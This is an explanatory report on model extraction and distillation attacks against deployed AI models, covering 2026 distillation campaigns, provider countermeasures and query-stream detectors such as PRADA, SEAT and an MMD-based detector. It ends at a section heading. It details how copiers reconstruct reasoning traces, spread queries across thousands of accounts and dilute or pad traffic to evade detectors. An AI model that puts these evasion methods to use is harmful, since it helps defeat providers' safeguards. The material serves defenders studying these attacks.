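# Protecting deployed AI models against extraction: query monitoring, encrypted replay memory and signed provenance records

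## How a deployed model can be copied, and what a defence can do about it

A deployed AI model is one that people outside the company that built it can use. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep them on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the provider runs the model and sends back an answer. The customer never receives the model, but one who asks enough questions and keeps the answers can build a second model that behaves much like the first. Computer scientists call this model extraction or model stealing.

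Research on model extraction is fairly young. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveyed more than a hundred papers on attacks and defences and found that nearly all dated from 2016 or later, with one precursor from 2005. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) set out the attack in the form researchers still use, in which someone who can only send queries, and knows neither the model's parameters nor its training data, tries to duplicate what it does.

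### Stealing the files, solving for the parameters, training a student

A trained model is stored as files of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The most direct way to steal the model is to break in and copy these files. Asokan's *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* lists the usual protections: a firewall around the service, hardware that shields a running program from the rest of the machine, and methods for computing on a model that stays encrypted. These protect against break-ins but not against a paying customer, because every answer from the API reveals information about the model. Model extraction, the subject of this report, uses those answers to copy the model without access to its files.

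Sometimes a customer can work out the parameters from outside. The simplest case in the 2016 paper is logistic regression, a small model that takes d numbers (facts about a loan applicant, say) and returns a probability (that the applicant will default). The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where x is the list of d inputs, w holds one weight for each input, and β is a constant. Take the logarithm of p/(1 − p) and the curve straightens out, leaving w·x + β. So every query yields one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, and with high probability d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for all of them.

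With a single input, two queries and school algebra are enough to recover the whole model. Suppose the service returns 0.269 for x = 0. The logarithm of the odds is then −1, so β is −1. If the service returns 0.731 for x = 1, the logarithm is +1, so w + β = 1 and w is 2.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on real services, attacking models they had trained in their own accounts rather than a victim's. On Amazon's service they copied a model trained on a data set of digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Decision trees, which sort an input by a series of yes-or-no tests, don't reduce to equations, so the attackers used the confidence value returned with each answer as a rough identifier for the input's path through the tree, and searched for the remaining paths. Copying a tree built from German credit data on the service BigML took 1,150 queries. Each copy agreed with its original on every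 input they tested.

None of this carries over easily to a large language model, which has billions of parameters and a much more complicated formula. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes recovering all the parameters as impractical at that size, though attackers can recover some components. For most purposes, a copier doesn't need the parameters anyway.

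The easier route is to train a student model on the answers. The copier writes a large number of questions, records what the target model (the teacher) replies, and uses the pairs as training data. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the quantity that the training makes as small as possible:

−Σᵢ Σₜ log P(token t of answer i | question i, earlier tokens of answer i)

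A token is a word or a piece of one, and P is the probability the student assigns to it. Training goes through the teacher's answer token by token, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. The formula doesn't include the teacher's weights, so the student can have a different design and be much smaller.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It is usually legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It becomes extraction when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes extraction campaigns that together involved more than 16 million exchanges. The student doesn't have to match the teacher at everything. A copier who wants a good programming assistant can ask only about programming, which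 is much less work than copying all of the model's abilities.

### What each side sees of one request

*Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example in which a customer asks the model Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Before it answers, the model writes a reasoning trace, a text for its own use, in which it divides 1071 by 462, takes the remainder, and continues dividing in this way until it reaches 21.

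The customer receives the answer, including any working the model shows in it, and can request a summary of the trace written by a different model. No setting returns the trace itself in readable form. The customer also receives an encrypted copy of the trace, called a reasoning block, which their software sends back with the next request so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

Some services return probabilities along with their answers. Most of the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2016 did so, and the equation-solving attack depends on those probabilities. The equivalent for a language model would be the probability of each candidate for the next token, from which a copier could see how close the teacher model came to writing something else.

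Providers hide the reasoning trace because it shows every step the teacher model took, so a student model can imitate the method instead of having to guess it from the answer (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). Ma and colleagues measured the difference with a small student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 74.9% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on full traces and 6.1% after training on final answers alone. This comparison is harsher than the one most copiers face, since a chatbot's visible answer usually includes some working.

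The provider sees the account, the payment method, the network address and time of each request, and the full text of the request and response. Anthropic reports using such traces to connect accounts that looked separate, for instance where they shared payment methods or coordinated the timing of their requests. But a reseller can run a proxy network, which spreads one customer's traffic across thousands of accounts so that it looks like the traffic of many customers. The provider then has the reseller's details rather than the copier's.

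The provider also cannot see how an answer is used, because the student model is trained later, on someone else's machines. A request for a greatest common divisor looks the same whether the sender is doing homework or assembling a training set. Most of the difficulty in defending a model comes from being unable to tell such uses apart.

### Preventing, detecting, proving

A provider can try to prevent copying, detect it as it happens, or prove afterwards that it took place. A defence can be judged by which of these it does and how much it burdens honest customers.

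Defences rarely prevent copying entirely. Tramèr and colleagues considered defending against their own attack by withholding the confidence values and returning only the predicted category. They could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, a 650-query attack would cost about 33 cents and one a hundred times longer about 33 dollars. These figures combine different services and models, so they give only a rough sense of scale. A defence of this kind makes copying more expensive, and its value depends on whether the new price is high compared with what the copy is worth.

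Detection means noticing the copier in the traffic and responding. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that detection cannot protect a model on its own, because it only informs the owner. The copier keeps any answers it received before the alarm. A good detector therefore has to be early as well as accurate, and it must not flag the many legitimate customers who also send thousands of similar requests.

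Once a suspicious model is on the market, the owner of the original wants to prove to a court or the public that it was derived from theirs. Asokan regards existing methods of prevention and detection as ineffective and puts more hope in using such proof as a deterrent. However, a copier will try to remove the evidence from the copied model, and a dishonest owner may try to fabricate evidence against a competitor who copied nothing. Asokan notes that research has concentrated on the copier. A test that catches every stolen model is still of little use if it also implicates models that were not copied.

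It pays to keep these aims apart, because a tool can be excellent for one and useless for another. Cryptography is the clearest example.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. The digest of "Hello", with a capital H, begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A company can therefore publish the digest of a document today, show the document next year, and let anyone check that it is the same document.

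A digital signature ties a statement to its signer, who keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Suppose a provider signs the sentence "Model A answered 21 to this question on 3 March". Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. If someone changes 21 to 22, the check fails. A valid signature doesn't show that the sentence is true, because a provider can also sign a false one.

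Authenticated encryption hides a message and reveals any change to it. The version that matters most for AI services also binds the message to associated data, which is context that stays readable. For example, a provider might encrypt the note "divide 1071 by 462" with the associated data "account 17, conversation 4". Someone without the key can't read the note, and decryption fails if they change one character of the encrypted text or submit it under account 18. The encryption binds the note only to the context the provider includes, so if the associated data were just "account 17", the note would decrypt in any of that customer's conversations. An exact copy sent again in the same context also passes every check, because nothing about it has changed.

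A hash chain protects a sequence of records by storing in each record the digest of the previous one. If someone later edits record 1, its digest no longer matches the one in record 2. They could also rewrite record 2 and every record after it, so the chain is convincing only if someone outside holds a copy of a recent digest.

A Merkle tree does a similar job for a large collection, and it lets a checker verify a single record without seeing the others. Building a tree for four records means hashing each one, hashing the first two digests together and the last two together, and then hashing those two results into a single digest, the root. To show that record 3 belongs to the collection, its owner supplies the record, the digest of record 4, and the joint digest of records 1 and 2. The checker recomputes the root and compares it with the original. Doubling the collection adds only one digest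 to the proof, so proving that a record belongs to a collection of a million takes about 20 digests.

Encryption, signatures and chains all work very well, but none of them protects the visible answer. The customer has paid to read it, and can use anything they can read to train a student model. Asokan also concludes that protecting a model's data with cryptography or special hardware does not stop extraction. Encryption can protect only material that the customer doesn't need to read, while signatures and chains can only help people establish later what happened.

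### What "encrypted replay memory" refers to

"Encrypted replay memory" is better understood as a description of several different systems than as the name of a product. All of them store past reasoning or exchanges in encrypted form so that a model or an investigator can go back to them. The systems differ in who holds the store and whom the encryption has to keep out.

The customer stores the model's encrypted reasoning blocks but must not be able to read them. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that providers often keep nothing from an API conversation on their servers between requests, so the customer's software has to carry the model's earlier thinking back and forth. Green found that the blocks behave like authenticated encryption, in that any change to the encrypted data causes an error. Replay is part of the design because blocks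 are meant to be sent back, but in 2026 researchers exploited a flaw that also let them replay blocks where they didn't belong.

An interaction log is the provider's own record of requests and answers. The provider encrypts it to keep intruders and curious employees from reading customers' conversations, and replays it by running old traffic through a new detector or by producing it in a dispute. The other party to a dispute has good reason to distrust the log, because the provider holds the key and could have rewritten it. Encryption does not solve this problem, but a hash chain or a Merkle tree can expose changes if someone other than the provider has kept the digests.

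The remaining use of "encrypted replay memory" is in systems that keep learning after release. A model trained only on new examples tends to get worse at what it learned before, so engineers keep a sample of old examples, called a replay buffer, and mix some of them into each new round of training. These examples may include customers' data, which is a good reason to encrypt them, and authenticated encryption would also reveal tampering in storage. The training program still has to decrypt the examples it trains on. This use is less relevant to model extraction than the ones involving blocks or logs, because encrypting the buffer protects the training examples but doesn't stop a customer from querying the API and saving the answers.

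## The distillation campaigns of 2026 and the countermeasures deployed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on answers they collected from its model Claude. By Anthropic's count, the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so it also accused them of breaking its regional restrictions.

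Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax's campaign, over 3.4 million to Moonshot's and over 150,000 to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps. Moonshot's requests covered tasks such as data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images, and it later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

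DeepSeek wanted more from Claude than answers to imitate. In some requests, it asked Claude to grade work against a rubric. In reinforcement learning, the student model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With Claude as the grader, the copier needs only the score. In other requests, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the real reasoning trace, but it is visible text, which no encryption covers. DeepSeek also asked for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

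Uren (2026) notes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of coordinated harvesting that month. OpenAI did so in a letter to Congress, and Google in a report.

Larger campaigns followed. In June Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers distillation alongside cyberattacks and fraud. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the report's main figures: campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, with more than 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba alone between May and July. The two Alibaba periods overlap by about five weeks, so adding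 the totals would count some traffic twice.

### How Anthropic recognised the campaigns

A single request rarely looks suspicious. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with transparent reasoning, as any business customer might. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of this prompt arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payments and coordinated timing, and their traffic patterns were identical, as if one program were dividing a single workload among them.

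To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running and checked its timing against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

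This evidence is fairly strong on who sent the requests but weaker on what the companies did with the answers, because Anthropic could not observe any training that took place. The match with MiniMax's product plans comes closest to linking the requests to training. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence, because the payment records and metadata are in Anthropic's own logs.

Some of these signals disappear when the copier changes method. Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had routed live customer conversations through Claude and used its responses as training data, so that users of Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, sometimes unknowingly got answers from Claude. One such query, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, had links to the Chinese military and sought analysis of surveillance footage. Routed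 conversations come from many people with real questions, so they lack the repeated wording that helped expose the earlier campaigns. The provider has to rely more on payments, timing and network addresses.

### What 670 exchanges per account means for limits

The 16 million exchanges average roughly 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, or about seven a day if spread over three months. A developer whose software calls Claude at every step of a task could send 670 requests in a few days without doing anything wrong.

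If Anthropic had allowed each account only 67 exchanges, a tenth of the average, the copiers would have had to settle for a tenth of the data or open 240,000 accounts instead of 24,000. The limit would also have made the service nearly useless to honest customers. The number of accounts a copier needs is the number of exchanges it wants divided by the limit per account, so such a limit hinders copying only to the extent that opening more accounts is difficult.

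The average number of exchanges per account also varied widely between campaigns. Anthropic counted only hundreds of accounts in Moonshot's campaign, and even 999 accounts would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges each. The Alibaba figures differ even more.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
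| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 | about 43,000, if these accounts carried all of it |

The accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day over the 45 days. At the summer peak of nearly three million exchanges a day, 3,500 accounts would have sent about 860 each. A daily limit of 100 exchanges per account would not have affected the average spring account and would have cut the summer traffic sharply, but it would also have stopped many legitimate businesses. A copier could also evade the limit by going back to using more accounts, each sending less.

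### Resellers and the trade in conversation logs

Businesses that supply accounts make it easier to open another one. Anthropic describes proxy networks that spread requests across its own API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude, and that replace banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

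Uren, drawing on Zilan Qian's profile of the market for ChinaTalk, describes how the suppliers divide the work. Some register accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers for verification codes or accept payment through Chinese systems. Intermediaries forge identity documents, and if those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the identity checks in person. "Transfer stations" then relay requests between Chinese customers and Anthropic and hide their origin. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who simply want to use the model.

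Chinese customers can pay resellers 70 to 90% less than the official price. The resellers manage this partly by collecting free sign-up credits and splitting one subscription among several people, and some cheat by charging for a leading model while sending the request to a cheaper one. They also sell logs of their customers' requests and the model's responses to companies that want training data.

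Buying logs avoids most of the defenses a provider can apply at its API. The buyer never has to send Claude a request, so it has no account to ban, and the requests in the logs came from users who asked for their own purposes. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists buying transcripts from resellers among Anthropic's September findings, along with using stolen credit cards and API keys.

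Logs bought from resellers have drawbacks. They contain whatever the resellers' customers happened to ask, which may not be the most useful material for training the student model. And since some resellers secretly substitute cheaper models, the buyer can't be sure that Claude wrote the answers.

### The US government's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about the campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes his accusation that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to escape detection and using jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, to expose proprietary information. The administration promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International's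 *Distillation AI Systems*. It also said it was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

Uren was unimpressed, pointing out that the government had committed only to explore measures, not to take any. The Alibaba campaign reported in Anthropic's June letter had begun the day before the memo and ran for another six weeks.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as describing distillation as "the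 core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

The advisory is most useful to defenders for its account of how the companies routed their requests. The agencies said the companies spread them across several providers and platforms so that nobody would see the whole operation. Some requests went through aggregators, services that offer many companies' models through one connection and automatically obscure details about the user. Anthropic's logs, for example, contain no record of what the same customer asked ChatGPT. The agencies therefore recommended that developers share intelligence with one another, as well as improve detection and change the responses they give to suspected distillers.

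Uren doubts that any of this will do much against such a profitable market. He thinks the export controls that the US government briefly placed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped everyone from using the models. He considers penalties against particular companies a more promising deterrent. Trade policy makes such penalties difficult to impose. The Commerce Department had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

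### Denials, doubts and the charge of hypocrisy

China's foreign ministry called the White House's accusation "slander", according to an Ars Technica report relayed by 4o4-ai. Z.ai had not answered a request for comment when Reuters covered Anthropic's October accusations against it, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Even if the accusations are right, it is hard to tell how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are uneven. A laboratory that lacks its own training pipeline for some skill can improve quickly by collecting answers from the best model in that area. But much distillation is more routine. Companies use a model to process and refine data they already have, and many APIs can do that work. The number of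 exchanges alone is therefore weak evidence of how much of a finished model came from Claude.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them, because Chinese progress that looks like independent innovation may depend on American models.

Critics also object that American laboratories built their own models from other people's work without permission. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, but treated keeping the pirated copies as a separate question. A company that relies on the fair use ruling is in an awkward position when it objects to others training on its model's output.

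The two situations differ because Anthropic's terms forbid unauthorised distillation and, by its account, the copiers used false identities to get around them. Its complaint is therefore strongest on fraud and breach of contract. The broader claim, that a developer should control what others learn from its model's answers, is much more open to the critics' objection.

### The October measures

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces. They include new restrictions on moving encrypted reasoning between accounts, conversations and models, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and penalties for accounts that keep trying.

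The classifier, a program that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden, works in two stages. Such systems typically run a fast check on all traffic and send only suspicious requests to a slower, more careful one. If the first check wrongly flagged 2% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, only 0.08% of honest requests would be blocked. Anthropic puts the actual false positive rate, the share of permitted requests blocked by mistake, below 0.1%. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, the company had internal and external teams attack the filters and then closed the workarounds they found. It considers the filters roughly as robust as those that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

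Anthropic also links accounts through signals such as similar wording, payment methods and request timing, and bans them together. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. At the summer peak, an Alibaba account sending about 860 exchanges a day would have completed roughly 70 in two hours. If every account lasted only that long, a copier would need about two million accounts to collect 151 million exchanges. As long as Anthropic keeps recognising the accounts, fast banning can achieve what a uniform limit cannot, without reducing honest customers' allowances. The stricter usage caps are similarly targeted at accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction.

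Charging for blocked requests makes it more expensive for a copier to keep rewording a request until some version gets past a classifier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic has charged since 24 September for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds, in categories where it puts the false positive rate below 0.1%. If one version in 50 gets through and the blocked versions are billable, the copier pays for 49 failures as well as the success. The charges are less of a deterrent to a copier using a stolen credit card.

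### What Anthropic counted

The headline figure is Anthropic's estimate that known distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens from its platform after the measures than before.

Companies can still use Claude's ordinary answers for distillation. A company can have Claude grade its student model's work, as DeepSeek did, without extracting any reasoning, and Claude's visible code and explanations remain useful training data. So the figure doesn't mean that distillation as a whole fell by 90 to 99%.

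KultureGeek points out that a fall in extraction attempts on Anthropic's platform can't show that the attackers gave up or that they didn't turn to other providers. A reseller could also sell transcripts of its customers' normal use of Claude, which would give the buyer the visible answers without any extraction attempt for Anthropic to count.

The estimate also counts only the distillers that Anthropic has identified. If a copier found a way to extract reasoning without being recognised, its tokens would drop out of the estimate and the defence would appear to have worked. A test by outside researchers would avoid this problem, because they would try to extract reasoning with and without the new measures and know how much they had obtained.

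Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the full set of measures and doesn't know how long the results will last, Radar Digital reports. Because Anthropic introduced the measures at different times, the overall fall doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, a reduction of at least ten times is large enough to matter even if the estimate is rather rough, and reasoning traces are the material Anthropic considers most valuable to a copier.

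### The cost to Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. If the price were $10 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $10 million.

The countermeasures can also block honest customers. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would block 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. How serious this is depends partly on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt and the classifier caught every one, about half of the blocked requests would still come from honest customers.

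Wrongly blocked requests are unlikely to be spread evenly among customers. Requests from a tutoring program that asks Claude to explain how it reached each step of a solution look much more like extraction than a translator's do, and far more than one in 1,000 of them could be blocked. Developers have also had to change their software to fit the new restrictions on conversations and reasoning, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic now bills for some blocked requests, so a legitimate customer may have to pay for a request that Claude never answered.

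## Detecting extraction from the stream of queries

Anthropic links accounts partly through payment methods and other details that a careful copier can disguise. The queries are harder to disguise because the copier needs useful answers to them. Since 2018, researchers have built detectors designed to spot extraction as it happens, using only the queries. The early detectors worked well against copiers who attacked an image model from a single account. Researchers have since had to address language models and copiers who use thousands of accounts.

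### PRADA and the distances between images

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) designed *PRADA* to protect image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "the digit 7" or "stop sign". They assumed that the copier had few real pictures and had to generate most of its queries. One attack of that period made new pictures by shifting every pixel of an old one by a fixed amount, in the direction that most increased the student model's error.

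Shifting pixels by a fixed amount leaves a pattern in the distances between pictures. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 picture of a digit shifts by 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the old and new pictures is √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8, whatever the digit (slightly less if some pixels were already fully black or white). Thousands of such pictures produce a spike in the distribution of distances near 2.8. Distances between ordinary pictures vary much more and roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

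PRADA keeps a separate history for each customer and checks each new image in four steps:

1. The model classifies the image, say as a 7.
2. PRADA compares the image with the customer's stored 7s and records the distance to the nearest one.
3. It stores the new image only if that distance is above a cutoff, which keeps near-copies from filling the history. The cutoff is the average nearest distance among the stored 7s, minus one standard deviation.
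4. Once it has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA discards the extreme ones and runs a Shapiro–Wilk test on the rest. The test gives a number between 0 and 1, with low values for data that depart from a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm if the number falls below a threshold set by the model's owner.

On a digit-recognition model, with the threshold at 0.96, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. Both attacks began with 100 real images, so the alarm came soon after the attacker switched to synthetic ones. Simulated honest customers set off no false alarms.

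PRADA had more trouble with traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.87 it missed one attack, because the attack's larger pixel shifts produced distances like those between real photographs. At 0.94 it caught the attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car. The car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached, so it also sent runs of very similar images.

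A copier who knows the method can pad their traffic with useless queries chosen to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding 1,600 useful queries to the digit model would take at least 4,764 extra queries for one attack and 14,274 for another. But a copier with enough real pictures doesn't need padding. *D-ADD* (2025) tested PRADA against an attack that copies a digit model by sending it photographs of clothing, and found that PRADA was insensitive to it. Because the photographs were real, the distances between them looked natural.

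### SEAT and the assumption of one account

SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner introduced in 2021, replaces PRADA's pixel distances with a learned measure of similarity. Its encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. The designers trained the encoder on images altered to mislead it, so that it would still match a manipulated image to its original. SEAT flags accounts whose queries include too many similar pairs.

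*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) summarises SEAT's original results. SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts, and copiers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Needing more accounts would hinder copiers substantially if accounts were hard to get, but the resellers described earlier supply them in bulk.

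PRADA and SEAT both group queries by account because the evidence is in how one sender's queries relate to each other. Splitting the queries across accounts removes much of this evidence. A thousand queries from one account form 499,500 pairs. Spread evenly over ten accounts, they form 4,950 pairs in each, or 49,500 in total, so a detector that compares queries only within accounts misses nine tenths of the pairs. PRADA is even easier to evade because it doesn't run its test until it has more than 100 distances. A copier with 24,000 accounts could send 100 queries from each, 2.4 million in all, without PRADA testing any of them. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that a copier with enough accounts could get around their detector.

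One remedy is to compare queries across accounts. *AdvQDet* (2024) does this for a different threat, in which an attacker keeps altering an image until a model misclassifies it. It checks each new image against past images from all users, so opening another account doesn't help the attacker. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for accounts whose images differed from the model's training data in similar ways, and identified accounts working together with more than 91% accuracy. Both methods were designed for images, but unrelated users are more likely to send matching queries in text. For example, a class of students may paste the same homework problem into a chatbot on the same evening.

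### Comparing a batch of queries with ordinary traffic

Liu and colleagues (June 2026) detect extraction without grouping queries by account. Their detector takes a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one customer or hundreds, and measures how far the whole batch differs from past traffic that the provider believes to be honest.

A ready-made language model first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. "How do I treat a burn?" and "first aid for burns" get similar lists. The detector then scores the similarity of two queries between 0 and 1, using the distance between their embeddings, and combines the scores into a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

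MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the window contains ordinary traffic, all three averages are about the same, say 0.30, and the result is close to zero. If it contains only extraction queries, which resemble one another (0.50) more than they resemble honest queries (0.25), the result is 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

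The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of honest batches and taking the value that 95% of the results stay below, so it needs no examples of attacks. About 5% of honest windows should exceed this threshold, but only 0.3% did. This is probably because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 reference batches, which makes the score steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used one reference batch instead of 20, false alarms rose to 5.3%.

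The detector was tested on 14 pairings of extraction queries with normal queries. In one, the extraction queries were medical questions written to extract a model's knowledge, and the normal queries came from real medical conversations with a chatbot. In another, both sides were the same kind of reading-comprehension questions, but only the extraction queries were wrapped in a template. In the other twelve, the extraction queries were generated from Wikipedia text, and the normal queries were the usual inputs for a particular task, such as film reviews or news stories.

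Liu and colleagues adapted six other methods to work on windows of text and included them in the comparison. Two were PRADA and SEAT. Mahalanobis distance, pseudo-class energy and DATE score how unusual individual queries are, and CAP measures how widely a batch ranges over possible queries. The table gives the share of honest windows that each method wrongly flagged and the share of hostile windows it caught at each proportion of extraction queries.

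| Method | False alarms | Caught at 5% extraction | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP, adapted | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
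| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The older detectors, in their original form, did even worse on text. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of extraction streams, so its alarms were essentially uninformative. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers.

### Diluted and distributed extraction

The detector does not use account names, so splitting a campaign among more accounts makes no difference if the provider pools their traffic. Detection depends on the campaign's share of the queries in the window. Liu and colleagues simulated pooled traffic by mixing extraction queries with legitimate ones, but did not model separate accounts.

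Mixing extraction queries with ordinary ones quickly weakens the signal, because MMD² shrinks with the square of the extraction share. In the example above, a window of pure extraction scored 0.30. If only 5% of the window is extraction, the expected score is 0.05² × 0.30 = 0.00075, or 400 times smaller. A larger window reduces the random variation that can hide such a small score. In a test on five of the pairings, with 5% extraction in each window, the detector caught 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows.

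Detection rates also varied widely between pairings, around the average of 59.0%. At 5% extraction, the detector caught every window containing the templated questions. It caught only 4% when the copier sent natural Wikipedia sentences to a service that normally answers yes-or-no questions about short passages.

Liu and colleagues also tested two copiers who chose queries closer to normal traffic. When extraction queries made up 5% of the window, one copier cut the detection rate from 84% to 70%, but its student model's accuracy at judging film reviews fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. The monitor still caught both copiers every time they supplied at least 10% of the window.

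The method depends on clean reference traffic. When extraction queries made up 5% of the reference, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows and caught only 0.3% of windows with 5% extraction. Its baseline for normal traffic included some extraction, so clean traffic registered as abnormal. A provider that starts monitoring during an extraction campaign could easily contaminate its reference in this way.

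Even a correct alarm leaves work to do. At 5% extraction, 75 of the 1,500 queries are hostile, and the detector doesn't indicate which.

### The same test on real conversations

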